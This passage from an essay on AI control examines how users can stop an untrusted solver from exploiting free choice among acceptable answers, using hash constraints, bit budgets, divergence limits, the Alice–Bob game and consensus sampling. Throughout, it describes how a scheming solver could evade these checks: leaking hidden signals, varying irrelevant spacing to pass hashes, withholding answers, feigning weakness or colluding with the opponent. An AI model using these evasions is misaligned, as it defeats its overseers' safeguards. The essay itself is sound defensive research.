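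Demeulemeester and colleagues therefore also design lotteries that give each person a fair chance. But an untrusted solver that built such a lottery could still choose between lotteries that give everyone the same chances. If the firm tosses one coin to decide between the all-A plan and the all-B plan, each customer has an even chance of either depot. Tossing a separate coin for each delivery gives customers the same chances, but the single coin leaves one depot or the other without work every day. A lottery over at most 21 plans can produce any achievable set of chances for 20 deliveries, so the solver could choose those few plans from more than a million.

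### A random order of priority

Random serial dictatorship doesn't need a list. The user puts the patients in a random order. The first patient keeps only the optimal solutions that include them, if there are any, the second does the same with what remains, and so on until the choice of patients is settled. This is the lexicographic rule with a random order, so the staged certificates for that rule work here too. The random order also removes the objection that whoever writes the rule can choose the order.

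If the choice among optimal solutions affects k patients, each has at least a 1 in k chance of a transplant, because each has a 1 in k chance of coming first. In every kidney exchange problem that Demeulemeester and colleagues tested, the worst-off patient had at least 40% of the best achievable chance. With 70 pairs, the method took 0.05 seconds, plus about one second to identify the affected patients. These tests used a trusted solver, and an untrusted one would also have to supply the proofs.

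A random order alone doesn't change the plan for the 20 tied deliveries, because the rule prefers depot A for each one and so returns the all-A plan in every order. The firm also has to toss a coin for each delivery to decide which depot the rule prefers, and the coins then determine the plan.

With a real constraint, this procedure makes some plans more likely than others. When depot B charges 6 and the budget is fixed at 102, the rule gives B a delivery whenever the coin lands on B and the budget allows it. The all-A plan needs 20 coin flips in a row to land on A, which happens about once in a million draws. If every allowed plan were equally likely, the all-A plan would have a 1 in 211 chance of being chosen.

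### Random weights

Another way to settle a tie is to give every part of a plan a random weight and ask for the acceptable plan with the lowest total weight. The isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani introduced in 1987, shows that this nearly always leaves only one plan.

Think of a plan as a set of items chosen from n possible ones. For 20 deliveries and two depots, there are 40 items, one for each delivery from each depot. The user gives each item a whole-number weight, drawn independently and with equal probability from 1 to N. Then, for any collection of acceptable plans,

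P(exactly one plan has the lowest total weight) ≥ 1 − n/N.

With 40 items and weights up to 4,000, the probability is at least 99%. It doesn't depend on the number of plans.

To see why, fix every weight except one item's. Let a be the lowest total among plans that contain the item, not counting the item's own weight, and let b be the lowest total among plans without it. The best plan with the item ties with the best plan without it only if the item's weight is exactly b − a. At most one of the N possible weights equals b − a, so the chance of such a tie is at most 1/N. If two plans share the lowest total, some item is in one but not the other, and that item has such a tie. Adding the chances for all n items shows that two plans share the lowest total with probability at most n/N.

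An algorithm designer may accept a much weaker guarantee. *Tight Algorithm for Connected Odd Cycle Transversal Parameterized by Clique-width* (2024) uses weights of at most twice the number of items, which gives a unique minimum at least half the time.

The guarantee of 99% is slightly pessimistic. Faber and Harris (2026), in *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma*, prove the best possible bound for cases where no acceptable plan contains all the items of another. Of the Nⁿ ways to assign the weights, at least

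n × (0ⁿ⁻¹ + 1ⁿ⁻¹ + … + (N − 1)ⁿ⁻¹)

leave a unique minimum. For 40 items and weights up to 4,000, that is about 99.5%. Delivery plans meet the condition because each contains exactly 20 items. In the tied case, the solver has a choice only when both depots get the same weight for some delivery. That leaves it 0.005 bits per plan on average, compared with 20 bits before, and it can't make these coincidences happen.

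Faber and Harris also allow each plan to start with its own fixed cost, so the user can add the weights to an existing objective. If costs are whole numbers, the firm can multiply them by 80,000, which is more than any possible difference between two plans' weights. A more expensive plan then can't win, and the weights only settle ties. The solver has to prove an optimality gap below 1 on a total of about eight million. This is demanding, but the weights needed grow slowly as items are added. With 1,000 items, weights up to 100,000 are enough for a 99% chance of a single best plan, and these are far smaller than the weights a full lexicographic order needs.

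The unique plan is random, but some plans may be far more likely than others. Suppose a firm can buy from one large supplier or from any ten of twenty small ones, which makes 184,757 acceptable plans. If each plan had an equal chance, the large supplier would almost never be chosen. With random weights, it is chosen more than 99% of the time, because one weight is nearly always smaller than the sum of ten. If relying on that supplier is dangerous, the weights make a very unlikely harm nearly certain.

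This also happened when Demeulemeester and colleagues added small random amounts to the objective in their kidney exchange problems. In almost all of the largest problems, the worst-off patient's chance was less than 5% of the best achievable. Random weights take the choice away from the solver, but the user still has to check which plans the weights favour. The method also requires a proof that the solution is exactly optimal, so it doesn't help a firm that accepts a 2% gap because it can't close it.

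### A condition that most plans fail

A hash constraint is a random condition that a known fraction of possible answers meets. The solver must find an acceptable answer that also meets it. Simon Fischer proposed this use of hash constraints in *How to safely use an optimizer*, published on the forum LessWrong on 29 March 2024. Fischer regards it as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built a powerful, untrustworthy Oracle.

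The technique goes back to Valiant and Vazirani, who asked in 1986 whether puzzles become easier when they have at most one solution. They took a puzzle made of yes-or-no variables and added random parity conditions. To make such a condition for the delivery plans, the user tosses a coin for each delivery to decide whether it belongs to a group. The user then tosses another coin to decide whether the number of deliveries in the group from depot B must be odd or even. Each condition rules out about half of the plans.

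If a puzzle has between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ solutions, adding k + 2 of these conditions leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 1/8. A fast method for puzzles with at most one solution would therefore give a fast randomised method for satisfiability and every other NP-complete problem. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists, so making the answer unique probably doesn't make hard problems easier for the solver.

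Fischer wants to leave many acceptable answers but no dangerous ones. Let S be the set of acceptable answers and D the dangerous ones among them. The user draws a random hash function h, which assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers with h(x) = 0. The function has to come from a strongly universal family, which means that for any two different answers x and y, and any two numbers a and b,

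P(h(x) = a and h(y) = b) = 1/m².

Each answer therefore passes with probability 1/m, and learning whether one passes doesn't change the probability that any other particular answer does. Twelve parity conditions form such a function with m = 2¹² = 4,096. For 20 deliveries, the user can choose these conditions at random with 252 coin tosses, instead of deciding separately whether each of a million plans passes.

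The proof has two parts:

1. **A dangerous answer is unlikely to pass.** Each passes with probability 1/m, so the chance that at least one does is at most |D|/m.
2. **Some acceptable answer probably passes.** On average, |S|/m of them do. Because the answers pass independently in pairs, their variances add up to less than |S|/m. For none to pass, the number would have to fall short of its average by the whole average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of this to the variance divided by the square of the average, which is less than m/|S|.

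Suppose 16 of the 1,048,576 tied plans are dangerous. The table shows what constraints of different sizes achieve:

| Size of constraint | Plans left on average | Chance that a dangerous plan passes | Chance that no plan passes | Solver's remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4,096 | at most 1/16 | less than 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| 12 bits | 256 | at most 1/256 | less than 1/256 | 8 bits |
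| 16 bits | 16 | at most 1/4,096 | less than 1/16 | 4 bits |

The 12-bit constraint balances the two risks. In general, they are equal when m = √(|D| × |S|), and each is then at most √(|D|/|S|). This limit is 0.1% if one acceptable answer in a million is dangerous, and 10% if one in a hundred is.

Even when the constraint works, the solver can choose among about 256 plans. It can use that choice to send eight bits or to help depot B. If we treat the 256 plans as independent random draws, the best plan for B gives that depot about 16 deliveries, compared with 10 in an average plan. A hash constraint therefore protects the user from rare disasters, but not from a bias that the solver can achieve with many different plans.

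The user can remove the solver's remaining choice by combining the constraint with a list. The solver lists all 256 or so plans that pass and proves that there are no others, and the user draws one at random. Every acceptable plan then has nearly the same chance of being chosen, and the risk of a dangerous one falls to about 1 in 65,536. The drawback is the proof, which the basic method doesn't require.

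### How large should the constraint be?

The user has to choose m without knowing how many acceptable or dangerous answers there are. Fischer suggests estimating the number of acceptable answers from similar, easier problems with known solutions. To estimate the number of dangerous ones, the user could ask for dangerous answers under looser and looser constraints and discard them. The second estimate relies on the solver's cooperation, because a solver that withheld dangerous answers would make them look rarer than they are.

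According to Pfau and Irving, the usual way to measure how many good answers exist is to tighten the constraint until the solver's results get worse. A dishonest solver could give worse results before the constraint forced it to, so that the user would settle for a looser constraint than necessary.

Tightening the constraint until only about one answer passes gives roughly the same result as a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks possible answers by quality and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a distribution that the user trusts. Any harm is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random draw from the whole distribution.

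For hash constraints, that distribution gives every answer the same probability. When depot B charges 6 and the tolerance is 2%, q is 211 divided by 1,048,576, so a harm could be up to about 5,000 times as likely as in a random plan. This bound is reassuring only if the harm is extremely rare among random plans. Equal probability is also a strange standard for programs, since most long programs that pass a test would be full of pointless code. Fischer notes that the user can instead give answers different weights and adjust the constraint to match.

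### Are dangerous answers rare?

The proof is useful only if dangerous answers are much rarer than acceptable ones. Fischer argues that an answer to a modest request is seldom dangerous unless something has carefully chosen it to serve another goal, and that answers that serve another goal very well are rare. For example, programs with a hidden backdoor that depends on an obscure compiler bug should be a tiny fraction of all valid programs.

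Gwern challenges this assumption by replying that computer systems are insecure by default. If a quarter of the acceptable plans left a database open to attackers, 262,144 of the roughly one million plans would be dangerous. Even an 18-bit constraint would leave about four plans, of which one would be dangerous on average.

Another commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* doubted that the assumption holds for a "pivotal act", an intervention large enough to change the world's prospects with AI. Such an act usually involves technology that could also be used to take over the world, so most successful plans would be dangerous. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious goals.

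Random selection doesn't protect against a danger that nearly every acceptable answer shares. One commenter imagined giving James Watt a nuclear power station without telling him about radioactivity. The user has to find this kind of danger by understanding the design, then add a requirement that excludes it.

So the method suits users who would be happy with a random acceptable answer but have no safe way to get one. The proof can't show whether that holds for a particular request.

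### What if the solver finds nothing?

With a million acceptable plans and a 12-bit constraint, an honest solver that can search the whole set should fail less than once in 256 queries. If it fails, loosening the constraint is risky because each bit removed doubles the expected number of dangerous plans that pass. With 16 dangerous plans, the chance that one passes could be 1 in 16 at eight bits, and at four bits one would pass on average.

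Drawing a new constraint of the same size is safer. If the solver withholds answers until a dangerous plan passes, each redraw adds at most 1/256 to its chance of success, so the user could redraw 15 times before the risk reached the level of a single 8-bit constraint. An honest solver should fail twice in a row less than once in 65,000 attempts. After two failures, the user should suspect that the solver is withholding answers, that it isn't capable enough, or that there are fewer acceptable plans than expected.

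A proof that no plan passes would clear the solver. Without one, a more capable solver might show which explanation is right, but a commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that the user would probably prefer to train the weakest system that could do the job, and that each extra condition may require a stronger one. Fischer liked the idea of using the weakest adequate system but doubted that anyone could measure a system's strength well enough, especially if it pretended to be weaker than it was.

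### Answers with thousands of free bits

Pfau and Irving reject hash constraints for the tasks they care about, because no efficient algorithm can meet a constraint large enough for answers with thousands of free bits. A solver that generates acceptable answers and tests each one needs about 4,096 attempts to meet a 12-bit constraint, but about 10³⁰¹ to meet a 1,000-bit one.

The constraint has to be that large because some choices make no difference to what an answer does. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where the programmer can use either one space or two. Every harmful program then exists in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions. The solver could get past a 12-bit constraint by keeping the harmful code and varying the spacing until a version passed. Ruling out every version would take more than 1,000 bits, and an honest solver that worked by trial and error would then never find an answer.

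Fischer suggests that with a limited Oracle, the constraint needn't rule out every dangerous answer, as long as it makes them too hard to find. This assumes that as the constraint tightens, the difficulty of finding acceptable answers doesn't grow faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones. Free spacing undermines this defence, because once the solver has found one harmful program, it can vary the spaces with almost no extra work.

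A better remedy is to remove the irrelevant choices first. A trusted program can delete comments, standardise spacing and rename variables in order of appearance, then apply the hash function to the result. The harmful program now has one version instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But this removes only the differences that the trusted program recognises. Two programs can do the same thing by different methods, and no general procedure can identify every such pair. Pfau and Irving instead look for a solution in training methods that encourage varied answers.

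Hash constraints therefore remain usable when answers are short and have a standard form, many answers are acceptable, and a random acceptable answer is nearly always safe. Suppose a firm has 40 deliveries, B charges 6, and the budget is fixed at 210, which is 5% above the minimum. About 1.2 billion plans qualify. A 20-bit constraint leaves roughly 1,200 of them, and the solver can find one by testing about a million plans, which a computer can do quickly. If 1,000 of the 1.2 billion plans are dangerous, the chance that any of those passes the constraint is at most 0.1%, and so is the chance that no plan passes.

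Fischer thinks the method could also handle machine-checked proofs, and it may suit them if a trusted program first puts each proof into a standard form.

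## If the choice cannot be removed, can its use be bounded?

A user who can't take the choice away from a solver can still limit what the solver can do with it. The user can limit the number of different answers, how far the solver's choices stray from an unbiased draw, or how much one model can influence an answer that several models produce together. Such limits can work well against long messages and slow-building bias, but most are weak against a harm that a single answer could cause.

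### A budget in bits

The contributor to the online discussion of safeguarded AI who suggested unique answers, normal forms and a box that only answers queries also considered problems where, despite these measures, many acceptable plans may remain and may differ in what they do, not just in their labels. The contributor then proposed counting the plans, with those that behave identically treated as one group. If the user can prove that there are at most N groups, the solver can send at most log₂ N bits per answer. The contributor suggested that about 2 bits a day might be a tolerable limit.

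A budget of two bits a day allows four distinguishable outcomes each day. Over a year, this adds up to 730 bits, or 146 letters at five bits each. Refusal counts as an outcome too, so a firm with this budget can leave the solver only three plans to choose from.

When depot B charges 6 and the tolerance is 2%, 211 plans pass, so the choice among them can carry 7.7 bits, well over the budget. The firm could ask for a new plan only every fourth day and reuse it in between, which would cut the rate to 1.9 bits a day. It could also add a hash constraint that leaves only a few plans, but it would then need a proof of how many are left.

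Reduced costs can sometimes give an upper bound on the count without a list, as they do in this example. For harder problems, this bound may be far above the true number, which is safe but could make the budget impossible to meet.

A tight limit on how much information can leak doesn't necessarily limit the worst-case harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from the old computer security problem of stopping a program from leaking the confidential data it handles. If the program and the recipient can coordinate, they can use whatever capacity is left to leak the few facts that matter most.

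Suppose the delivery solver can see when the warehouse alarm is switched off for repairs, which happens one night in a thousand. It sends the last delivery from depot B only on the day before such a night, and a thief who knows the signal learns when to break in. Averaged over all days, this signal carries 0.011 bits a day, less than 1% of the budget. A firm that relies on a budget should therefore also keep facts like this away from the solver.

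The budget does little about hidden aims either, since a single bit can be enough to give depot B all of the business.

### Distance from an even draw

For problems with too many acceptable plans to meet any budget, the contributor proposed making the solver choose at random and proving that its choice is nearly unbiased. The measure of bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the solver returns plan y with probability P(y), and an unbiased draw would return it with probability Q(y), the divergence is

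D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the solver favours some plans over others. The contributor took Q to be the average of all correct behaviours. With N acceptable plans, each has probability 1/N under Q, and the divergence is log₂ N minus the entropy of the solver's choice. More randomness therefore means less divergence, which is why this approach is also called entropy regularisation.

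In the tied case, a solver that always returns the all-B plan has a divergence of 20 bits. The solver that chooses at random among the plans with at least 12 deliveries from B has a divergence of 1.99 bits, because those plans make up a quarter of the total. This second solver would comply with a limit of 2 bits a day while giving B about 1,045 extra deliveries a year.

It could do slightly better for B by tossing a biased coin for each delivery. If each one goes to B with probability p, the divergence is

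20 × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)).

No other method gives B more deliveries on average for the same divergence, so this formula shows what each limit permits:

| Limit per plan | B's deliveries per day, at most (average) | Extra deliveries for B per year (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 10.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 bits | 10.8 | 300 |
| 1 bit | 12.6 | 960 |
| 2 bits | 13.7 | 1,340 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 3,650 |

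A limit on divergence covers both threats. It restricts the solver that returns the all-B plan every day, which a limit on messages alone would miss. It also limits messages, because a solver has to draw plans from different distributions to send different messages. If all of these distributions are within C bits of the same Q, a reader learns at most C bits per plan on average.

The limit is stricter than necessary in one respect. A solver that follows a fixed tie-breaking rule and always returns the all-A plan has no freedom, yet its divergence from the even draw is 20 bits, the same as that of a solver that always favors depot B. A limit on this divergence therefore excludes the rule, so a user has to choose between a fixed rule and a random draw.

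The 2-bit limit is also too loose to prevent rare disasters. Suppose one of the 1,048,576 tied plans is dangerous. A solver could return that plan on about one day in eight, choose uniformly at random on the other days, and stay within the limit. Divergence is an average over everything the solver does, so it can stay small even when one plan becomes about 130,000 times more likely.

### Who supplies the randomness?

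A single plan is not enough to measure a divergence, so the contributor proposes that the solver commit to a policy, a procedure that turns random bits into a plan. The bits would come from a stream of certified randomness, with evidence that nobody could have chosen or predicted them. The user can then examine the policy to prove a bound on the divergence or to estimate the divergence with a known chance of error.

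The contributor wanted to train such policies with generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet builds an answer one step at a time and is trained to make the probability of each finished answer proportional to its reward. If every acceptable plan has a reward of 1 and every other plan has a reward of 0, a perfectly trained network is equally likely to produce any of the acceptable plans.

In the delivery example, 211 plans pass when B charges 6. Of these, 191 send the first delivery from A and 20 send it from B, so the network has to learn to choose A with probability 191/211. It then has to do the same for the second delivery, counting only the plans that match its first choice. Each step requires at least a rough estimate of how many acceptable plans follow from each option. For hard problems, counting solutions is generally much harder than finding one.

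*Unexploitable search* accepts that an ideal GFlowNet would leave no room for hidden information but gives two reasons why it may not help in practice. Finding the ideal policy is usually intractable, and training that falls short of it can raise entropy in ways unrelated to safety, such as varying variable names in a program. For example, if each depot has two identical vans, a solver can send every delivery from depot B and pick the van at random. Its choices then have 20 of the 40 possible bits of entropy, but depot B still gets all the business.

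A commenter in the discussion of safeguarded AI expected computing time to grow roughly with log(1/ε) as the permitted leakage ε shrinks, which would make zero leakage unattainable. The commenter thought about one bit per sentence might be feasible. A text of 1,000 sentences could then leak 1,000 bits, so a user might be able to rule out a leak of a gigabyte but not a small one. I suspect the larger obstacle is sampling the solutions even roughly uniformly, since log(1/ε) only doubles when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

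### What happened to the idea at ARIA

This work fit naturally within Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, also suggested to Pfau and Irving that a game could control entropy. One commenter on the approach predicted that enough training with a GFlowNet objective would reduce hidden messages to an acceptable level. The commenter hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025, modelled on studies that plant hidden behaviour in a model and then try to train it away.

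In November 2025 the programme stopped selecting a team for machine-learning research because Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the updated programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million intended for fine-tuning models went to verification tools instead. A GFlowNet objective would have been applied during fine-tuning.

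Nora Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the programme now focuses on cybersecurity and that a planned round of projects on physical systems, such as energy grids, was cancelled. The four questions guiding the tooling work cover what people can model formally, how to store and search proofs, how people and AI systems can work on proofs together, and how society should govern the results. None covers what a solver could hide in its choice. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, so the cancellation isn't evidence that limits on divergence would have failed.

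### A game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving's alternative, which Pfau posted in May 2025, is to train the solver in a game that punishes predictable choices. Alice is the solver and Bob is her opponent:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, which labels every possible answer as "evil" or not.
2. Alice returns an answer without seeing the classifier.
3. If the classifier doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
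4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't evil by the same classifier.

The last rule stops Bob from winning by condemning everything. Nobody needs to know the solver's hidden aim, because Alice must prepare for every classifier Bob might choose.

Suppose four plans are tied, and Bob's most demanding classifiers each accept one plan and reject the other three. If Alice returns one plan 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, Bob can choose a classifier that accepts only one of the rarer plans, and Alice wins 20% of the time. Bob can always accept only the plan she uses least, so her best strategy is to use all four equally and win 25% of the time. With a million tied plans, choosing evenly wins only one game in a million on average, and any bias would lower her chance further. If neither player has limits on computing power,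 the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose evenly among the high-scoring answers while Bob picks at random which one to accept.

An even choice among the high-scoring answers is safe only if enough of them are good. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score, such as a version that removes a subtle flaw without looking worse. They call this the symmetric solutions assumption and conclude from it that at least half of Alice's answers are good.

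The conclusion requires a slightly stronger assumption, that each bad answer has a different good partner. Suppose a program has ten places where a coder could insert a subtle flaw. Removing the flaws from any of the 1,023 flawed versions gives the same clean program, so the original assumption holds, but all the flawed versions share one good partner. A uniformly random choice among all the versions therefore returns the clean program less than 0.1% of the time, although each particular flaw is absent half the time.

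### Making the game practical

At equilibrium, Alice makes the same even draw as a perfect GFlowNet, so the game is useful only if its equilibrium is easier to approach. Pfau and Irving propose giving Bob a small set of classifiers. Bob writes a short prompt, and an answer counts as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without. Short prompts can describe properties that people care about, such as "uses an outdated library", but not an arbitrary renaming of every variable, so Alice doesn't need to randomise over names.

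Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with entropy penalties on individual tokens if prompts can describe every safety-relevant property in a length that grows only logarithmically with the answer's length. They also point out a new danger. If Alice and Bob share a hidden aim, Bob can avoid the classifiers that would expose it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the game could make a good model worse. For any classifier that flags insecure code, Bob can choose the opposite one, which flags secure code. If Alice always writes secure code, Bob picks the opposite classifier, produces an insecure program that scores equally well, and wins. To protect herself, Alice has to write insecure code about half the time. Greenblatt saw no way to get from "evil half the time" to "almost never evil" and thought this made the proposal unworkable.

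The game's designers answered that most high-scoring answers are harmless, so a model that always behaves well is already close to an even draw. Greenblatt replied that this relied on the ideal, intractable equilibrium that the small set of classifiers was meant to avoid. A further answer was that only a tiny share of Bob's possible prompts concern safety. Bob would mostly use other prompts against a harmless Alice, such as one that requires the answer to draw on a particular paper. If Alice had a hidden aim, he would choose prompts that her favourite answers fail, and she would find it hard to serve that aim across many tasks.

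The answer also distinguished three goals, from weakest to most demanding. The first is that Alice's answers cover nearly all reasonable options, the second is that she can't make her flaws all serve one aim, and the third is that flaws of any kind are rare. The designers conceded that the third probably wouldn't hold for backdoors in code when Bob's classifiers are prompts. The game is therefore a possible defence against a solver that leans towards depot B every day, but not against one that needs only one backdoor.

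In the same discussion, the designers described a test that would convince them. Researchers would train a model on code with vulnerabilities, then on the game. The method would pass if the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples.

### Staying close to what people would do

Greenblatt preferred to measure divergence from people's behaviour. Partway through an AI's work, a person takes over and continues as effectively and safely as they can. Training then penalises the AI for continuing in ways that a person would be unlikely to choose. Since asking a person every time would be too expensive, a second AI learns to imitate these continuations and estimates how likely a person would be to choose each one.

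This changes which plans are suspicious. If human dispatchers return the all-A plan nine days in ten, a solver that always returns it is 0.15 bits from the human standard, although it is 20 bits from an even draw. A solver that prefers depot B is penalized heavily. Greenblatt argues that exploiting a free choice often means doing something that would look odd to a person, whereas an even draw treats odd and ordinary answers alike.

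An early reply complained that the penalty, like an entropy penalty, would act on individual tokens. Its writer withdrew this after reading the details and worried instead that the method needs a continuing supply of human work and holds the AI back once it is better than people at the task. For example, a brilliant plan that a dispatcher would find once in a billion attempts incurs a 30-bit penalty, whatever its purpose. The designers had in mind AI systems that do research at or beyond human level, and did not want to assume that capable people would be available to demonstrate such research. They could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method if such people were cheap to consult.

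Using a base model not trained for the purpose as the standard would avoid human work. Greenblatt was wary of this because a base model might itself be scheming, or be much less capable than a person. Human continuations had slightly more evidence behind them, since the discussion already linked to early experiments on the topic.

### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from a different resource, a group of models of which some are safe, though nobody knows which. The user has k models and expects at least s of them to be safe. The method then runs for up to R rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random and takes one answer y from it. It looks up the probability that every model gives to y and accepts y with probability

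(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If no round produces an accepted answer, the method abstains.

Suppose three solvers handle the tied deliveries. Two are honest and pick uniformly at random from all 1,048,576 plans, while the third always returns the all-B plan. With s = 2, the method accepts a plan from an honest solver about three times in four. It accepts the all-B plan from the third solver about three times in a million, because the honest solvers are so unlikely to pick that plan. Without this test, picking one of the three solvers at random would return the all-B plan on a third of days.

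The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for every set of unsafe answers, even one the user cannot describe. The method also leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. Kalai and colleagues prove this by showing that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who sees R answers drawn from the safe models and either picks one or refuses.

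With R = 3, the leakage is at most 2 bits, which matches the suggested daily budget if the firm asks for one plan a day. But the guarantee protects against rare disasters much better than a 2-bit limit on divergence does, because it limits how much the probability of each answer can rise, not just the average rise. A dangerous plan that an honest solver would return once in a million draws can appear at most three times in a million under this guarantee, but as often as one day in eight under the divergence limit.

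Common biases still affect the accepted plans, but less strongly. If the third solver draws evenly from the plans with at least 12 deliveries from B, the accepted plans give B 10.6 deliveries on average. That is about 210 extra deliveries a year, compared with 1,045 when this solver is used alone.

In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai explains when the factor R matters. If even the best model has a 5% chance of complying with a malicious prompt, multiplying that by ten makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee is more useful against planted vulnerabilities and hidden messages, which a safe model should produce with negligible probability. The safe models also have to be safe on the same prompt. Copies of one model would probably share its hidden aims, and if all three solvers favour depot B, the method will return plans that favour it.

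### How often the method abstains

The price of the guarantee is that the models have to overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to many of the same answers. For two models, the overlap is the sum over all answers of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by Δ, the chance of abstaining is at most

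(1 − Δ/2)ᴿ.

For the two honest solvers above, Δ = 1, so the method abstains at most one time in eight with R = 3.

Small differences between honest models add up in long answers. Suppose one honest solver sends each delivery from B with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6. Their overlap is about 0.66 for 20 deliveries but only about 0.001 for 1,000. In the second case, the user would need roughly 1,000 rounds to ensure an answer at least half the time, and the guarantee would only limit the increase in risk to a factor of 1,000 and the leakage to 10 bits. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which language models had very little overlap even when trained with identical methods.

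The method works even less well with ordinary optimisation solvers, because they are deterministic. If two honest solvers always return different plans, they have no overlap and the method always abstains. If both follow the same tie-breaking rule, they overlap completely, and a third solver can never get a different plan accepted. A firm with two honest solvers could thus enforce a canonical plan without the proofs that a single solver would have to supply. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest steering all the language models towards one canonical distribution, for example by having large models give short hints to a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything. Short, tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas also tend to overlap more.

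The method needs the exact probability of each answer. For a language model, this can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. The calculation is harder if the model reasons at length before it answers, because many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer and the method would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated images normally, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. The third source's images looked ordinary to the eye, but a decoder could recover the number from every one.

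| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three sources | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The researchers call the test a sanity check, and its conditions were also favourable. Both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the dishonest source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it easy to reject. In a second experiment with random 64-bit strings, the two honest sources differed slightly, and the method suppressed long hidden messages much more strongly than short ones. A one-bit message is hard to suppress because an honest source sends it by accident half the time.

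### Which limit fits which problem?

| Method | What the user has to assume | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in bits | A proof that few different plans pass | Length of messages | Follows from counting |
| Divergence from an even draw | A policy close to an even draw, and trusted random bits | Messages and average bias | Proof of the limit; an experiment proposed |
| Alice–Bob game | Good answers near bad ones; no collusion; training that converges | Aims that need many coordinated answers | Argument for ideal players; a test proposed |
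| Closeness to human continuations | Capable people, and a faithful imitation of them | Answers a person would be unlikely to give | Early experiments |
| Consensus sampling | Enough safe models with enough overlap | Messages, and the risk of any unsafe answer | Proof; two small experiments |

For certified optimisation, consensus sampling looks the most promising of these when a firm has several independently built solvers, because plans are short, solvers can follow a common rule, and the checker has already confirmed the quality of every answer. With a single solver, the firm must rely on a budget or a limit on divergence, and neither helps much when one bit is enough to cause harm.

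All of these limits apply to each answer separately, so the user has to add them up. At 2 bits a day, consensus sampling permits the same 730 bits a year as the simple budget. Kalai and colleagues leave repeated interactions as an open problem. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK's AI Security Institute invites work on the wider problem of proving what AI systems can and cannot hide in their outputs.
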